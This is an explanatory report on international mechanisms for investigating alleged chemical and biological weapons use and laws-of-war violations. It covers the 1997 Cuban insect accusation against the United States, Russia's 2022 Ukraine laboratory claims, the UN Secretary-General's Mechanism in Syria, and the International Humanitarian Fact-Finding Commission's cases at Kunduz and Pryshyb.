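The US government said that its pilot had noticed the airliner below him and had used a smoke generator to mark his position because he was unsure whether the crew had seen him. It also said that the tank normally used for pesticide was carrying extra fuel.

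Cuba answered with a technical report, which its UN ambassador submitted in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997). The report said that international aviation rules did not mention smoke signals, that air traffic control was responsible for keeping the two planes apart, and that the pilot had never reported using smoke. Aviation reference works did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on this type of plane. The main fuel tanks held enough for about six and a half hours of flight, and the trip took five and a half. The flight request also described a ferry flight, so the pesticide tank should have been empty.

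Some of these points are good. It is odd that the pilot did not mention smoke when the controller asked him about a problem. American accounts of the equipment also varied. The State Department said the sprayers could not operate because the tank held fuel, while a US spokesman said there was no spraying equipment on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba Accuses U.S. of Waging Bug Warfare*. The argument about fuel is weaker. An hour's reserve is not much for a single-engine plane over open sea, so a pilot might well have wanted more. And if the tank was empty, as the flight request implied, it could not have been carrying insects.

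### How the insect travels

Cuba's estimate of when the insects arrived is consistent with the flight on 21 October, but also with many other dates. By Cuba's own figures, a generation takes 15 to 21 days, so three or four generations take 45 to 84 days, and the insects could have arrived at any time between late September and early November. Hurricane Lili crossed Cuba on 18 October. Michael Parrella, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that the insect often reaches new areas in plant material and even on hurricanes. Counting generations could not distinguish an arrival by storm from an arrival by plane three days later.

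The planting date of the potatoes raises another difficulty. The farm planted them around 10 November, 38 days before the insects turned up and almost three weeks after the flight. Any insects from the plane must have lived on something else in the meantime, which they could have done because they also feed on weeds. But planting a field can bring in plant material and soil from elsewhere, and Cuba's own note lists both among the ways the insect spreads.

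The argument from distance works only if the insect moves mostly by itself. Bragard, Dehnen‐Schmutz and colleagues (2019), in *Pest categorisation of Thrips palmi*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, found that it has only a moderate ability to spread unaided. It travels mainly on infested fruit and plants, or in packing material and soil. Authorities in the European Union reported it more than 2,100 times between 1995 and 2018, on plant material from 28 countries. An insect that arrives with cargo can start an outbreak wherever the cargo goes, not only on the coast nearest to an infested country.

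Cuba's list of infested neighbours also left out Florida, where the insect had been found by 1991. The vegetable farms of southern Florida are less than 300 kilometres from Matanzas. This weakens the argument that a natural infestation should have begun in the east, but it also means that the insects could have been collected in the state from which the plane took off.

The insect may also have arrived more than once. *Invasion Biology of Thrips* (2005) explains that foreign thrips that establish themselves in a new area have often arrived there by accident several times over a long period. By mid-1997 the worst-affected province was Habana, next to Matanzas, with about 6,000 of the 9,000 infested hectares, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997) from EPPO, a plant protection body for Europe and the Mediterranean. The insect may have spread from Matanzas, as Cuba believed,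 but its distribution would also fit several separate arrivals.

Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who had served on UN inspection missions in Iraq, later studied this accusation and eleven others that Cuba had made since 1962. Tamayo (1999), in *Journal rebuts Castro charge of U.S. biological warfare*, reports that he concluded nature or trade was the most likely cause in every case. Zilinskas worked from published documents and did not visit Cuba. He acknowledged that he could not disprove the accusations and complained that Cuba had never released the most basic scientific data behind them.

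The outbreak would probably have looked much the same if the insect had arrived in a crate of vegetables, so the outbreak's time and place add little to what the airliner's crew saw. None of this proves that the plane released only smoke.

### Three days in Geneva

Cuba complained to the United States in December 1996 and then took the matter to the UN. Dissatisfied with the answers, it asked Russia on 30 June 1997 to convene a consultative meeting. Zanders and Hart note in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that no state had started such a procedure since the treaty entered into force in 1975.

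The depositaries held the informal meeting on 31 July and the formal one from 25 to 27 August, just inside the 60-day limit. Ian Soutar, the British ambassador, chaired the formal meeting, with vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia. About 80 members attended, according to the *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997).

It was unclear whether the treaty covered insects. A British draft of 1969 had mentioned "infestation", but the final text does not. In *Treaties are like Roses* (2022), an article for the magazine CBRNe World, Jean Pascal Zanders, founder of the research site The Trench, writes that the states with doubts, including the United States, agreed to hear Cuba without conceding the legal point. They could have tried to block the meeting.

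Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their cases, and then made further statements. Other members also spoke, but all the arguments seem to have taken place on the first day. Cuba also asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already explained the facts, and the meeting did not act on the request.

By the last day, members disagreed about whether they had finished. Some said they had not had time to resolve everything. Others thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. As a compromise, members could send written observations, including the views of their own technical experts, by 27 September, and Soutar and the vice-chairs would report by the end of the year.

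Soutar told Voice of America it was clear that the plane had crossed Cuba and that there was an infestation, but the meeting could not establish "a formal, causal link between the two events" (Schlein 1997, *Cuba / US Biological*). The delegates saw no need at that stage for a field investigation.

UNIDIR counts thirteen states that sent observations, and Zanders counts twelve. Several wrote that Cuba had not substantiated its accusation or that there was no causal link. China and Vietnam said they could not draw definite conclusions. Cuba and the United States then commented on the others' observations. On 15 December Soutar told all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time.

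The deadlines run from the request, not from the event, so they could do little to prevent a long delay. The meeting opened ten months after the flight. By then the insect had spread through much of western Cuba, which made the first outbreak harder to trace.

### A procedural success

James Revill, who wrote UNIDIR's account, nevertheless calls the 1997 consultation a procedural success. Both governments had their say, the geographical mix of vice-chairs gave the process legitimacy, and the one-month limit kept the written stage short. Inviting Cuba and the United States to comment created a second round of argument. Zanders similarly credits the meeting with managing the conflict, since the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and let the matter rest.

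They could let the matter rest partly because Cuba took it no further. Cuba did not request specialised assistance, for instance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Meteorological Organization. Nor did it seek an investigation of alleged use under the Secretary-General's Mechanism or complain to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The United States could have asked for an international investigation in Cuba, or for independent genetic tests to show where the insects came from, but it did not.

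Routine technical checks could have addressed some of the open questions. An aviation engineer could have examined whether the plane had a smoke generator and whether its sprayers could release live insects. An entomologist could have compared the Cuban insects with those from Florida and the rest of the Caribbean. A match with Haiti or Jamaica would have made the American plane a less likely source, but a match with Florida would have been inconclusive, because insects from there could have come by plane, by ship or on the wind.

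Revill's assessment is fair if the aim was to let two hostile governments argue in an orderly way. The process achieved very little as fact-finding, because it only gathered opinions on the cases the two governments had prepared. It could easily have reached the same conclusion if Cuba's accusation had been true.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

Russia requested the second consultative meeting on 29 June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the treaty through US-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Both governments denied the accusation. Russia had been making similar accusations against Western programmes in former Soviet countries since at least the early 2000s. The programmes began after the Soviet Union broke up and aimed to stop weapons expertise from spreading.

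Russia said it had asked both governments for answers and received none. Zanders could find no formal exchange like the one between Cuba and the United States. Russia had instead gone to the Security Council three times between March and May. Each time, UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. They pointed to the consultation procedures in Article V.

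Cuba's accusation concerned one flight and one insect species, while Russia's covered years of work in many laboratories and kept changing in its details. Russia's accusation was also about research, which the treaty's central ban does not mention. Members may even develop and produce dangerous agents if they can justify the types and quantities for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Public health laboratories also store pathogens, so finding them in a laboratory is weak evidence of a violation.

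Much of Russia's documentary evidence was less secret than Russia suggested. Some of the papers had been publicly available for years, including on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv, and both accused governments had reported on the work to other treaty members. Russia also argued that Ukraine had destroyed pathogens after the invasion to hide illegal work. It was reasonable to ask about the destruction, but the World Health Organization had advised it to avoid an accidental release in the fighting.

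The meeting opened on 26 August, two days before the deadline, and continued in early September under György Molnár of Hungary. The programme set aside two days for the accusations and replies, one for other members, and one for the report, considerably more time than Cuba had received. The United States and Ukraine replied at length, but the meeting ended on 9 September without a consensus on whether they had answered Russia's questions. Revill had predicted in July that a clear conclusion was unlikely and that exchanging evidence would not necessarily change the minds of governments that had already taken sides.

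Unlike Cuba, Russia went beyond consultation and in October 2022 lodged the treaty's first complaint under Article VI. Its evidence included a US patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes, though a patent does not show that anyone built the device, let alone used it in Ukraine. Russia proposed that a commission of all 15 Security Council members investigate and report by the end of November.

When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no state had a veto. The proposed commission was also poorly suited to investigate the accusation. Three of its members had already rejected the accusation, a fourth had made it, and Russia's draft would have given the commission about four weeks to examine laboratories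 in a country at war.

A better-designed investigation would still have had trouble gaining access. A UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter a laboratory in Russian-occupied territory, and Zanders thought Ukraine was unlikely to give it. It was also unclear whether Russia would accept an independent finding against it, since it had rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria.

### Talks on a compliance mechanism

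After the Cuban case, Soutar concluded that members needed an effective protocol to the treaty as soon as possible. In The CBW Conventions Bulletin (1997), Tibor Tóth, who chaired the protocol negotiations, called a verification system for biological weapons a "missing link". The negotiations stopped in 2001, so when Russia made its accusation in 2022, members had to use the same procedure as in 1997.

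UNIDIR suggested more modest changes in 2022. Members could give the treaty's small support unit a role in private consultations between governments. They could set money aside for consultative meetings, which have no budget even though UN rules now require funds in advance. They could also agree on how specialised assistance would work, which no state has ever requested. The last change would probably be the most useful, because neither the 1997 nor the 2022 consultative meeting had a source of technical evidence independent of the governments in dispute.

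In late 2022, after the Security Council vote, the review conference did not agree on any of this, but it created the current working group on verification. The group may propose legally binding measures, but only by consensus. In December 2024 its members were close to an agreement when Russia blocked it. The agreement would have set up one body to review scientific developments and another to promote international cooperation, with further work on verification to follow.

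The talks continued through 2025 and 2026 without producing a compliance mechanism. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system might help spot unusual patterns in trade records, scientific papers or disease reports. But it would not give anyone the right to enter a suspicious laboratory, and the accused government could dispute its output as easily as a foreign intelligence report.

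Voluntary visits are easier to arrange, but an accuser can ignore them. In 2018 Georgia invited other members to a US-backed laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had repeatedly accused of violating the treaty. Russia turned the invitation down because such visits have no formal status under the convention. Members could remove that objection by giving the visits formal status, but Russia would have to agree.

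## The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

Russia's complaint about the laboratories in Ukraine failed in the Security Council. A state that believes someone has actually used a chemical or biological weapon can report the attack to the UN Secretary-General, who can send investigators without a Council vote.

### Who decides, and how fast

The General Assembly set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism on 30 November 1987 in resolution 42/37 C, adopted without a vote. It asked the Secretary-General to investigate when any UN member reports a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons in breach of the Geneva Protocol or customary law, and to report the results to all members. The Security Council backed the mechanism in August 1988 in resolution 620. According to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, the Council also decided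 to consider measures immediately if anyone used chemical weapons again, taking the Secretary-General's investigations into account.

The detailed rules are in document A/44/561, the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). Six experts, including a Soviet general and a scientist from the US arms control agency, wrote the rules and approved them unanimously. The General Assembly endorsed them in 1990.

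A government that reports an attack should describe the place, the weapon, the casualties and any samples it has. The 2007 version of the reporting form, in UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, also includes a question about what first aroused suspicion and space to name a suspect. The Secretary-General should decide whether to investigate, within 24 hours if possible, with advice from outside specialists called expert consultants, and should send any team within another 48 hours. Under the rules, the Secretary-General should refuse only in extraordinary circumstances, for instance when the evidence is still weak after follow-up questions, or when too much time has passed to establish the facts.

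The six experts described all of this as recommendations, and none of it obliges a state to let investigators in. Under these recommendations, members "should be called upon not to refuse" a team, and if one does refuse, the Secretary-General should look for evidence in neighbouring countries.

The Secretary-General is legally independent of the Security Council in deciding whether to investigate, but less independent politically. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, note that Secretaries-General have consulted Council members before launching an investigation. Any permanent member can also veto a Secretary-General's second term.

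Once admitted, the team should be free to interview anyone it considers necessary. The host may attach an observer and receive duplicate samples. The team divides its samples into three sets and adds indistinguishable clean samples to them. Two laboratories test their sets first, and the third normally tests its set only if their results conflict or are inconclusive. An expert who disagrees with the majority can record a dissent in the final report. A similar rule might have spared the OPCW some of the trouble over its Douma investigation, in which an inspector's dissenting assessment was leaked.

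### From yellow rain to Azerbaijan

The Mechanism grew out of earlier inquiries. The first began in 1980, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The United States blamed Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against the inquiry, and none of the accused governments would cooperate with the investigators. The team found signs of some toxic substance but could not tell whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Independent scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" reported in South-East Asia probably had a natural cause.

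The inquiries in Iran between 1984 and 1988 were much more successful, because Iran, the victim, had asked for them and let the teams in. They confirmed repeated chemical attacks during the war with Iraq. Both superpowers initially opposed the inquiries. The Soviet Union thought only the Security Council should decide on them, while the United States hoped Iraq would win the war and was prepared to overlook what it did. Western governments and the Council later named Iraq as the perpetrator.

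Two cases followed in 1992. Mozambique's government accused the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, but the investigators could not confirm that one had taken place. In the other case, Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons, and Armenia requested an investigation to clear itself. The team went to Azerbaijan and found no evidence of use. Armenia is one of the few accused states to have requested an investigation under any of these procedures and benefited from the result.

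### Five months to reach Damascus

The Mechanism was then not used for two decades. On 19 March 2013 the Syrian government accused "armed terrorist groups" of firing a rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and releasing a gas that killed 25 people. The next day it asked for an independent mission, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon established one on 21 March. France and the United Kingdom wrote to him that day, asking him to investigate Khan al-Asal and two other alleged attacks. The United States later blamed the Syrian government for Khan al-Asal, so both the government and its accusers wanted the attack investigated.

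Ban appointed a Swedish professor, Åke Sellström, to lead the mission, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The team assembled in The Hague on 2 April, and an advance party waited five weeks in Cyprus. Syria had asked about one incident, but from March to May UN officials kept telling it that the Secretary-General had to consider every credible allegation. The two sides settled the terms only in mid-August, according to the mission's final report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). The investigators arrived in Damascus on 18 August, five months after the request, though under the 1989 rules they should ideally have set off within three days.

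Meanwhile, they had used the option of investigating from a neighbouring country. In Turkey, they interviewed witnesses to a 29 April attack on Saraqib and watched the autopsy of a woman who had died after it. Several of her organs showed traces of sarin.

The agreement with Syria gave the team 14 days to investigate Khan al-Asal, Saraqib and a third site, Sheikh Maqsood. On the third day of its work, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Dozens of governments asked Ban to send the team there, and he made Ghouta the priority. The Security Council met on the day of the attack and supported a prompt investigation. The team needed the Syrian government's consent and separate arrangements with the other parties to the conflict. From 26 to 29 August, the fighting stopped for five hours a day while the investigators worked.

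Because of Syria's own request in March, trained investigators were in Damascus at the time of the worst attack. Without that request, a team would probably have arrived much later, if at all. Fighting prevented the team from ever reaching Khan al-Asal, and by September the team considered environmental samples from the site almost worthless.

### Seven attacks, five degrees of certainty

Governments reported 16 incidents in all. The mission dropped nine of them because it lacked sufficient or credible information, and investigated the rest.

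| Attack (2013) | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | Sarin in rockets, the surroundings, and survivors' blood and urine | "Clear and convincing evidence" of use on a relatively large scale |
| Khan al-Asal, 19 March | Interviews and hospital records | Credible information, but no independent verification |
| Jobar, 24 August | Sarin traces in soldiers' blood | Probable use on a small scale |
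| Saraqib, 29 April | Sarin traces in one victim's organs | Evidence suggests use on a small scale |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Sarin traces in blood collected by Syria, but not in the mission's later samples | Evidence suggests use on a small scale |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Negative blood tests | Not corroborated |
| Sheikh Maqsood, 13 April | Almost none | Not corroborated |

Sellström's covering letter lists the first five as places where chemical weapons had been used. Later accounts, including one by Jakob and colleagues, list only four confirmed cases. Either count is defensible because the mission worded its findings cautiously, but the evidence from Ghouta was much stronger than the evidence from the other sites.

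At Ghouta, the team collected the samples itself. An inspector kept them in sight or under seal until they reached the OPCW's laboratory. The team filmed the packing and sealing, as well as the preparation of the wipes used for sampling. More than 50 interviews with survivors and health workers supported the laboratory results.

The mission was strict about outside evidence, whichever side its source supported. Russia submitted a report of sarin use at Khan al-Asal, in an attack Syria had blamed on the rebels, and France submitted one of sarin use at Saraqib, where the government was suspected. The mission studied both reports but relied on neither because it could not verify who had held the samples.

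The mission made more use of blood that Syrian doctors had taken from soldiers after the attacks at Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya. DNA tests showed that the blood came from the soldiers the mission had met, but could not show when the doctors had drawn it or where the soldiers had been exposed to sarin. The mission took its own blood samples about a month after the attacks, and only one, from a Jobar soldier, tested positive. It also visited the Jobar site, but mine clearance had already disturbed the ground. The mission acknowledged that it could not link the patients in either case to the alleged attack and site.

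One of its arguments about Khan al-Asal is weak, namely that no party in Syria denied that someone had used chemical weapons there. Each side blamed the other, so neither had a reason to deny it. The hospital records are better evidence, since those from five hospitals fit a sudden mass poisoning by an organophosphorus compound, one of the group of chemicals that includes sarin.

### A report without a culprit

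Ban asked the mission to establish the facts about alleged use, gather and analyse data, and report to him. Its terms of reference did not include identifying who was responsible, and the final report does not name a perpetrator for any of the attacks.

The Mechanism's general rules do not require investigators to stay silent about who was responsible. They direct investigators to report anything they learn about a weapon's origin, and laboratories to report impurities that might reveal where an agent came from. Jakob and colleagues think the general mandate at least implicitly allows attribution, depending on the request and the politics of the case. A narrow mandate may have made access easier in 2013, because Syria was both host and suspect. But it also left governments to argue about who carried out the Ghouta attack, even after a conclusive report. They had to create separate bodies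 to identify those responsible for later attacks in Syria.

The attack on Ghouta led Russia and the United States to pressure Syria into joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's membership made the OPCW responsible for investigating later allegations there.

In December 2013 Ban ordered a review of the mission. UNODA, which manages the Mechanism, published the results in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical, Bacteriological (Biological)* (2015) and concluded that the Mechanism was effective, impartial and objective. The office in charge could be expected to reach that verdict, but the review also identified practical problems. It stressed that a mission depends heavily on the host's cooperation, called for security experts on the team, and recommended better coordination between UN departments, which led to a permanent internal task force.

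### Use but not possession

The Mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons. A state that suspects its neighbour of producing anthrax for military purposes can't invoke it until someone appears to have released the anthrax. Most of Russia's accusations against the Ukrainian laboratories concerned research and storage, so they would not have qualified. Cuba's accusation about the crop duster might have, because Cuba alleged a release.

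According to UNODA, the OPCW now investigates alleged use of chemical weapons, except in cases involving states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it assists the Secretary-General. There is no equivalent organisation for biological weapons, and UNODA has concentrated its preparations on them. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* lists the three investigations carried out under the current rules, but all of them concerned chemical weapons, and the Mechanism has not yet been tested on a real biological case.

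A biological attack would be harder to prove than a chemical one. Sarin does not occur in nature, so finding it in a rocket crater is nearly conclusive evidence of an attack. Finding plague bacteria in a patient does not show that there was an attack, because people also catch plague naturally. Investigators would have to look for unusual patterns, such as a disease in the wrong season or nearly identical germs in patients far apart. Even signs of genetic engineering would not be conclusive, because the germ might have escaped from a legitimate laboratory.

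In September 2022, Germany hosted a ten-day exercise in Berlin to practise investigating alleged biological weapons use under the Mechanism. In the scenario, a fictional country had an outbreak of drug-resistant plague, mainly among refugees, and suspected a hostile neighbour. Nineteen experts from 16 countries had to deal with difficult border officials, reporters and interviews through interpreters. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), who had helped to organise or evaluate the exercise, concluded in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* that the Mechanism was ready for use but that the experts needed better planning and more practice in interviewing and sampling. UNODA and its partners have since added courses on both skills. Because the affected country in the scenario had asked for the investigation, the exercise provides little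 evidence of how a team would perform in a country whose government wanted it to fail.

Laboratories have had more regular practice. Little was known before 2017 about what the laboratories nominated by governments could do, according to *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General’s Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons*. A German project, RefBio, now sends them test samples to identify. Participants at an annual workshop held by Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory have discussed the problem that a new automated test may be scientifically useful but unsuitable for an investigation if outsiders can't see how it reached its result.

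### Russia's attempts to change the rules

In 2020 Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to begin reviewing the 1989 rules. Russia also wrote in the draft that alleged biological attacks should be handled only under the Biological Weapons Convention. That would have sent accusations to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The position resembles the Soviet objection of the 1980s.

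The Assembly's disarmament committee rejected the draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, which it considered too dominated by Western countries. Russia left the Council out of its next two drafts, but these also failed, by 64 to 31 in 2021 and 65 to 30 in 2022, with 77 abstentions each time. Russia separately proposed new rules for investigating complaints made to the Council under the Biological Weapons Convention.

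Russia argued that technology had changed greatly since the 1980s. Opponents replied that the rules still worked, as their use in Syria had shown, and that only the Secretary-General could start a revision. Some accused Russia of trying to undermine trust in the Mechanism. Jakob and colleagues, whose research came partly from a German project to strengthen the Mechanism, defend the existing text as general enough to fit new situations.

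The procedural objection to a review is less convincing than the political one. The UN's own rules call for periodic reviews by the Secretary-General, who should consider members' proposals and submit revisions to the Assembly if it asks for them, so a request from the Assembly would have been appropriate. But the 2020 draft gave other governments good reason to fear what Russia wanted from a review, and reopening a text that the Assembly had endorsed by consensus would have put that consensus at risk.

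### Experts on call

The Mechanism has no inspectors of its own. In July 2026 its roster listed 649 qualified experts who could join a mission, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter, names five people on the office's support team. The roster is uneven across regional groups. In November 2024 the Western group of states had nominated 47 of the 92 laboratories then listed, while Latin America and the Caribbean had nominated one.

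Experts on the roster are not necessarily trained or available. UNODA contacts the experts and laboratories every year to see who responds. It has held seven basic courses since 2022, the latest in Johannesburg in July 2026 for 16 people. If every course were that size, the seven would have reached about 110 experts. Some of the other experts on the roster trained under earlier programmes.

Governments fund the training through voluntary contributions. In its January 2026 newsletter, UNODA warned that donors' budget problems had made funding for the year "less predictable" and might force it to do less. The United Kingdom contributed $847,500 in March, and UNODA completed three courses by mid-July. It also scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for the week ending 4 December.

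*Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a 2023 article, calls for much more money and a wider range of donors, including private foundations. More donor governments would also make the Mechanism harder to dismiss as a Western project. UNODA singled out six countries for thanks in July 2026, and only South Africa was outside Europe and North America.

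## The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) has had elected members since 1991 but has carried out only two missions, neither at the request of a state at war. Governments have used the Secretary-General's Mechanism several times, although it has no standing team of investigators. The IHFFC covers serious violations of the laws of war in general, so it could investigate a bombed hospital or a massacre of prisoners as well as a gas attack.

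### Article 90

The commission's legal basis is Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions' rules on wars between states. *Fact-Finding in International Law* (Braverman, 2026) reports that some governments in the negotiations wanted compulsory inquiries, while others saw these as an intolerable intrusion on their sovereignty. As a compromise, a state that joins the Protocol can choose whether to make a separate declaration accepting the commission's competence.

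A declaration only has effect between states that have both made one. If two of them go to war, either can request an inquiry into a serious violation by the other, and the commission needs no further consent. A state outside the war that has made the declaration can also request an inquiry, according to a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In all other cases, a party to the conflict may request an inquiry, but the other parties concerned must agree to it.

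Lawyers disagree about what happens when only one side has made the declaration. Braverman thinks that a state which has never accepted the commission could demand an inquiry into one that has. Celia Schmadl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Sleeping Beauty Has Awoken* (2024), argues that this would be unequal, since the accepting state could not do the same. Schmadl's reading fits the text better, because a declaration applies only in relation to states "accepting the same obligation". Braverman's reading would also give governments a good reason never to make a declaration.

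The states that have accepted the commission elect its fifteen members every five years. The members have included doctors, judges, senior officers, diplomats and legal scholars. For each inquiry, five of them form a chamber with two further people, one appointed by each side. The chamber invites both sides to present evidence and can gather its own, including by visiting the scene. It must show both sides everything it finds and let them challenge it.

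The commission sends its report to the parties and may publish it only if all of them ask. The state that requests the inquiry pays the costs in advance and recovers half from the state it accuses, unless the parties agree otherwise. These rules are much more useful to two governments that want to settle a dispute quietly than to one that wants to persuade other countries that its enemy has committed a crime.

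### Seventy-eight declarations, and one withdrawal

Article 90 required twenty declarations before the commission could exist, which took until 1991. In late 2025 the IHFFC told the UN that 78 of the Protocol's 175 members had accepted its competence, most recently Andorra and Honduras. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that currently accepts it. The accepting states elected new commissioners in Bern on 20 November 2026. They include Nataliia Hendel of Ukraine, whom 43 of 70 states supported, according to *Backed by 43 of 70 states, Ukrainian female expert joins Geneva Conventions’* (Mukhina, 2026).

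In the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024), Charles Garraway, a former commissioner, partly blames the commission's long inactivity on the lack of any conflict between two states that had accepted its competence. This explanation stopped being a good one in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Krivenko points out in *What does Russia's withdrawal from the jurisdiction of the International Fact-Finding Commission* that the Soviet Union had accepted the commission's competence in 1989, and Russia had kept that declaration in force. Ukraine had made its own declaration at about the same time as the Soviet Union.

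For more than five years, Ukraine or any other accepting state could have requested an inquiry without Russia's permission, but none did. Russia denied that its forces were fighting in eastern Ukraine and would certainly have disputed the commission's competence there. It could not easily have made that argument about the Kerch Strait, where it openly used force against Ukrainian naval vessels in November 2018. The commission offered its services to both governments nine days later, and both refused.

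Russia withdrew its declaration in October 2019. The Russian Foreign Ministry explained in its *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019) that the commission had not functioned effectively in almost thirty years and that most members of the Protocol did not recognise its competence. UNIAN's *Kremlin publishes law revoking Protocol Additional to 1949 Geneva Conventions* quotes two further complaints from the law that President Vladimir Putin signed the next month: Russia was paying contributions without having a member on the commission, and others might abuse the commission's powers.

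The commission had done very little, but Russia could have requested inquiries itself throughout that time. The fear of abuse probably mattered more, since Russia was in conflict with Ukraine, which could start an inquiry into Russia's conduct. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine could no longer do so.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, US aircraft bombed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing patients and staff. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, did not want to rely on American, NATO and Afghan investigations, so four days later it called for an inquiry by the commission.

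A charity can't request an inquiry. The following week, MSF said that a state it did not name had formally requested one, according to Nebehay's *MSF says global body asked to investigate US bombing of Afghan hospital*. The request was not enough because neither the United States nor Afghanistan had accepted the commission's competence. The conflict was also a civil war with foreign forces on the government's side, while Article 90 was written for wars between states. The commission has said since the 1990s that it will also investigate civil wars, but only if the parties agree.

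The commission offered its services to both governments. The United States declined, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC)*. The US government accepted responsibility for the attack and published part of its own military investigation. MSF replied that the American account amounted to "an admission of an uncontrolled military operation", but that MSF could not be satisfied with a military investigation alone.

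Even if both governments had agreed to an inquiry, MSF might not have received the public answer it wanted. Reports under Article 90 are private by default, and either government could have prevented publication. MSF was not a party to the conflict, so it would have had no right to see the report. The inquiry could still have been useful, because independent experts might have tested the military's explanation against its own records.

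Since Kunduz, the commission has made many of its offers public. Garraway writes that it used to keep them secret, which made it look less active than it was. The table lists some of the offers and the known responses.

| Date of offer | Incident or conflict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Kunduz hospital | The United States declined |
| December 2018 | Kerch Strait | Russia and Ukraine declined |
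| October 2020 | Nagorno-Karabakh | No reply recorded from Armenia or Azerbaijan |
| December 2020 | Tigray, Ethiopia | No reply recorded |
| June 2021 | Yemen | No reply recorded |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | No reply recorded from either side |
| April 2024 | Israeli strike on aid workers in Gaza | Poland accepted |

### A mine near Pryshyb

The commission undertook its first mission at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was not a party to any war. The OSCE had unarmed civilian monitors in eastern Ukraine. On 23 April 2017 an explosion hit one of their armoured vehicles near Pryshyb, in a part of Luhansk province controlled by Russian-backed separatists. It killed an American paramedic, Joseph Stone, and injured the two other people on board. Stone was the first member of the monitoring mission to die in the conflict,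 according to RFE/RL's *The Moment An OSCE Vehicle Explodes In Ukraine*.

Ukrainian prosecutors treated the explosion as a terrorist act. If someone had deliberately attacked the monitors, the OSCE would have had to reconsider whether they could continue patrolling. On 18 May the OSCE's secretary-general signed an agreement with the commission's president for an independent forensic investigation. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and vice-president of the commission, led the team and chose its members from candidates the commission proposed, in consultation with the OSCE.

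The team inspected the site, the vehicle and material collected at the scene. It also interviewed witnesses, reviewed documents and had forensic doctors analyse the injuries. The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* identifies the most likely cause as a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine with a pressure fuse. The mine lay on a slight bend, where the rear wheels probably followed a different line from the front ones. This would explain why it exploded under the back of the vehicle.

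The team used the traffic on the road to estimate when the mine was laid. Heavy civilian vehicles often used the road, so a mine was unlikely to have lain there for months without exploding. The team thought it had most probably been there for a day or two, though several days were possible if passing vehicles had narrowly missed it.

The team concluded that the monitors were probably not the target. They rarely used the road and had planned the patrol late, and there was little opportunity to lay a mine once they had set out. But whoever laid the mine had broken the laws of war, because civilians were widely known to drive there. This conclusion doesn't depend much on exactly when the mine was laid, since one laid a week earlier would have endangered the same traffic.

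The team's mandate excluded criminal responsibility, and the public summary does not identify who laid the mine. The mine's origin is weak evidence, because both sides had mines of Soviet design. UN human rights monitors reported that spring that all sides were still laying new mines. The location in separatist territory makes it more likely that the separatists laid the mine, but does not prove it.

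The team may have lost some evidence because of the long delay before the inspection. The OSCE and the commission took 25 days just to reach an agreement, although a permanent body should be able to start quickly. By comparison, the OPCW had an advance team in Salisbury 15 days after the poisoning. The commission's members were already in office when the mine exploded, but its usual procedure did not fit the request, so it had to negotiate a new one with the OSCE.

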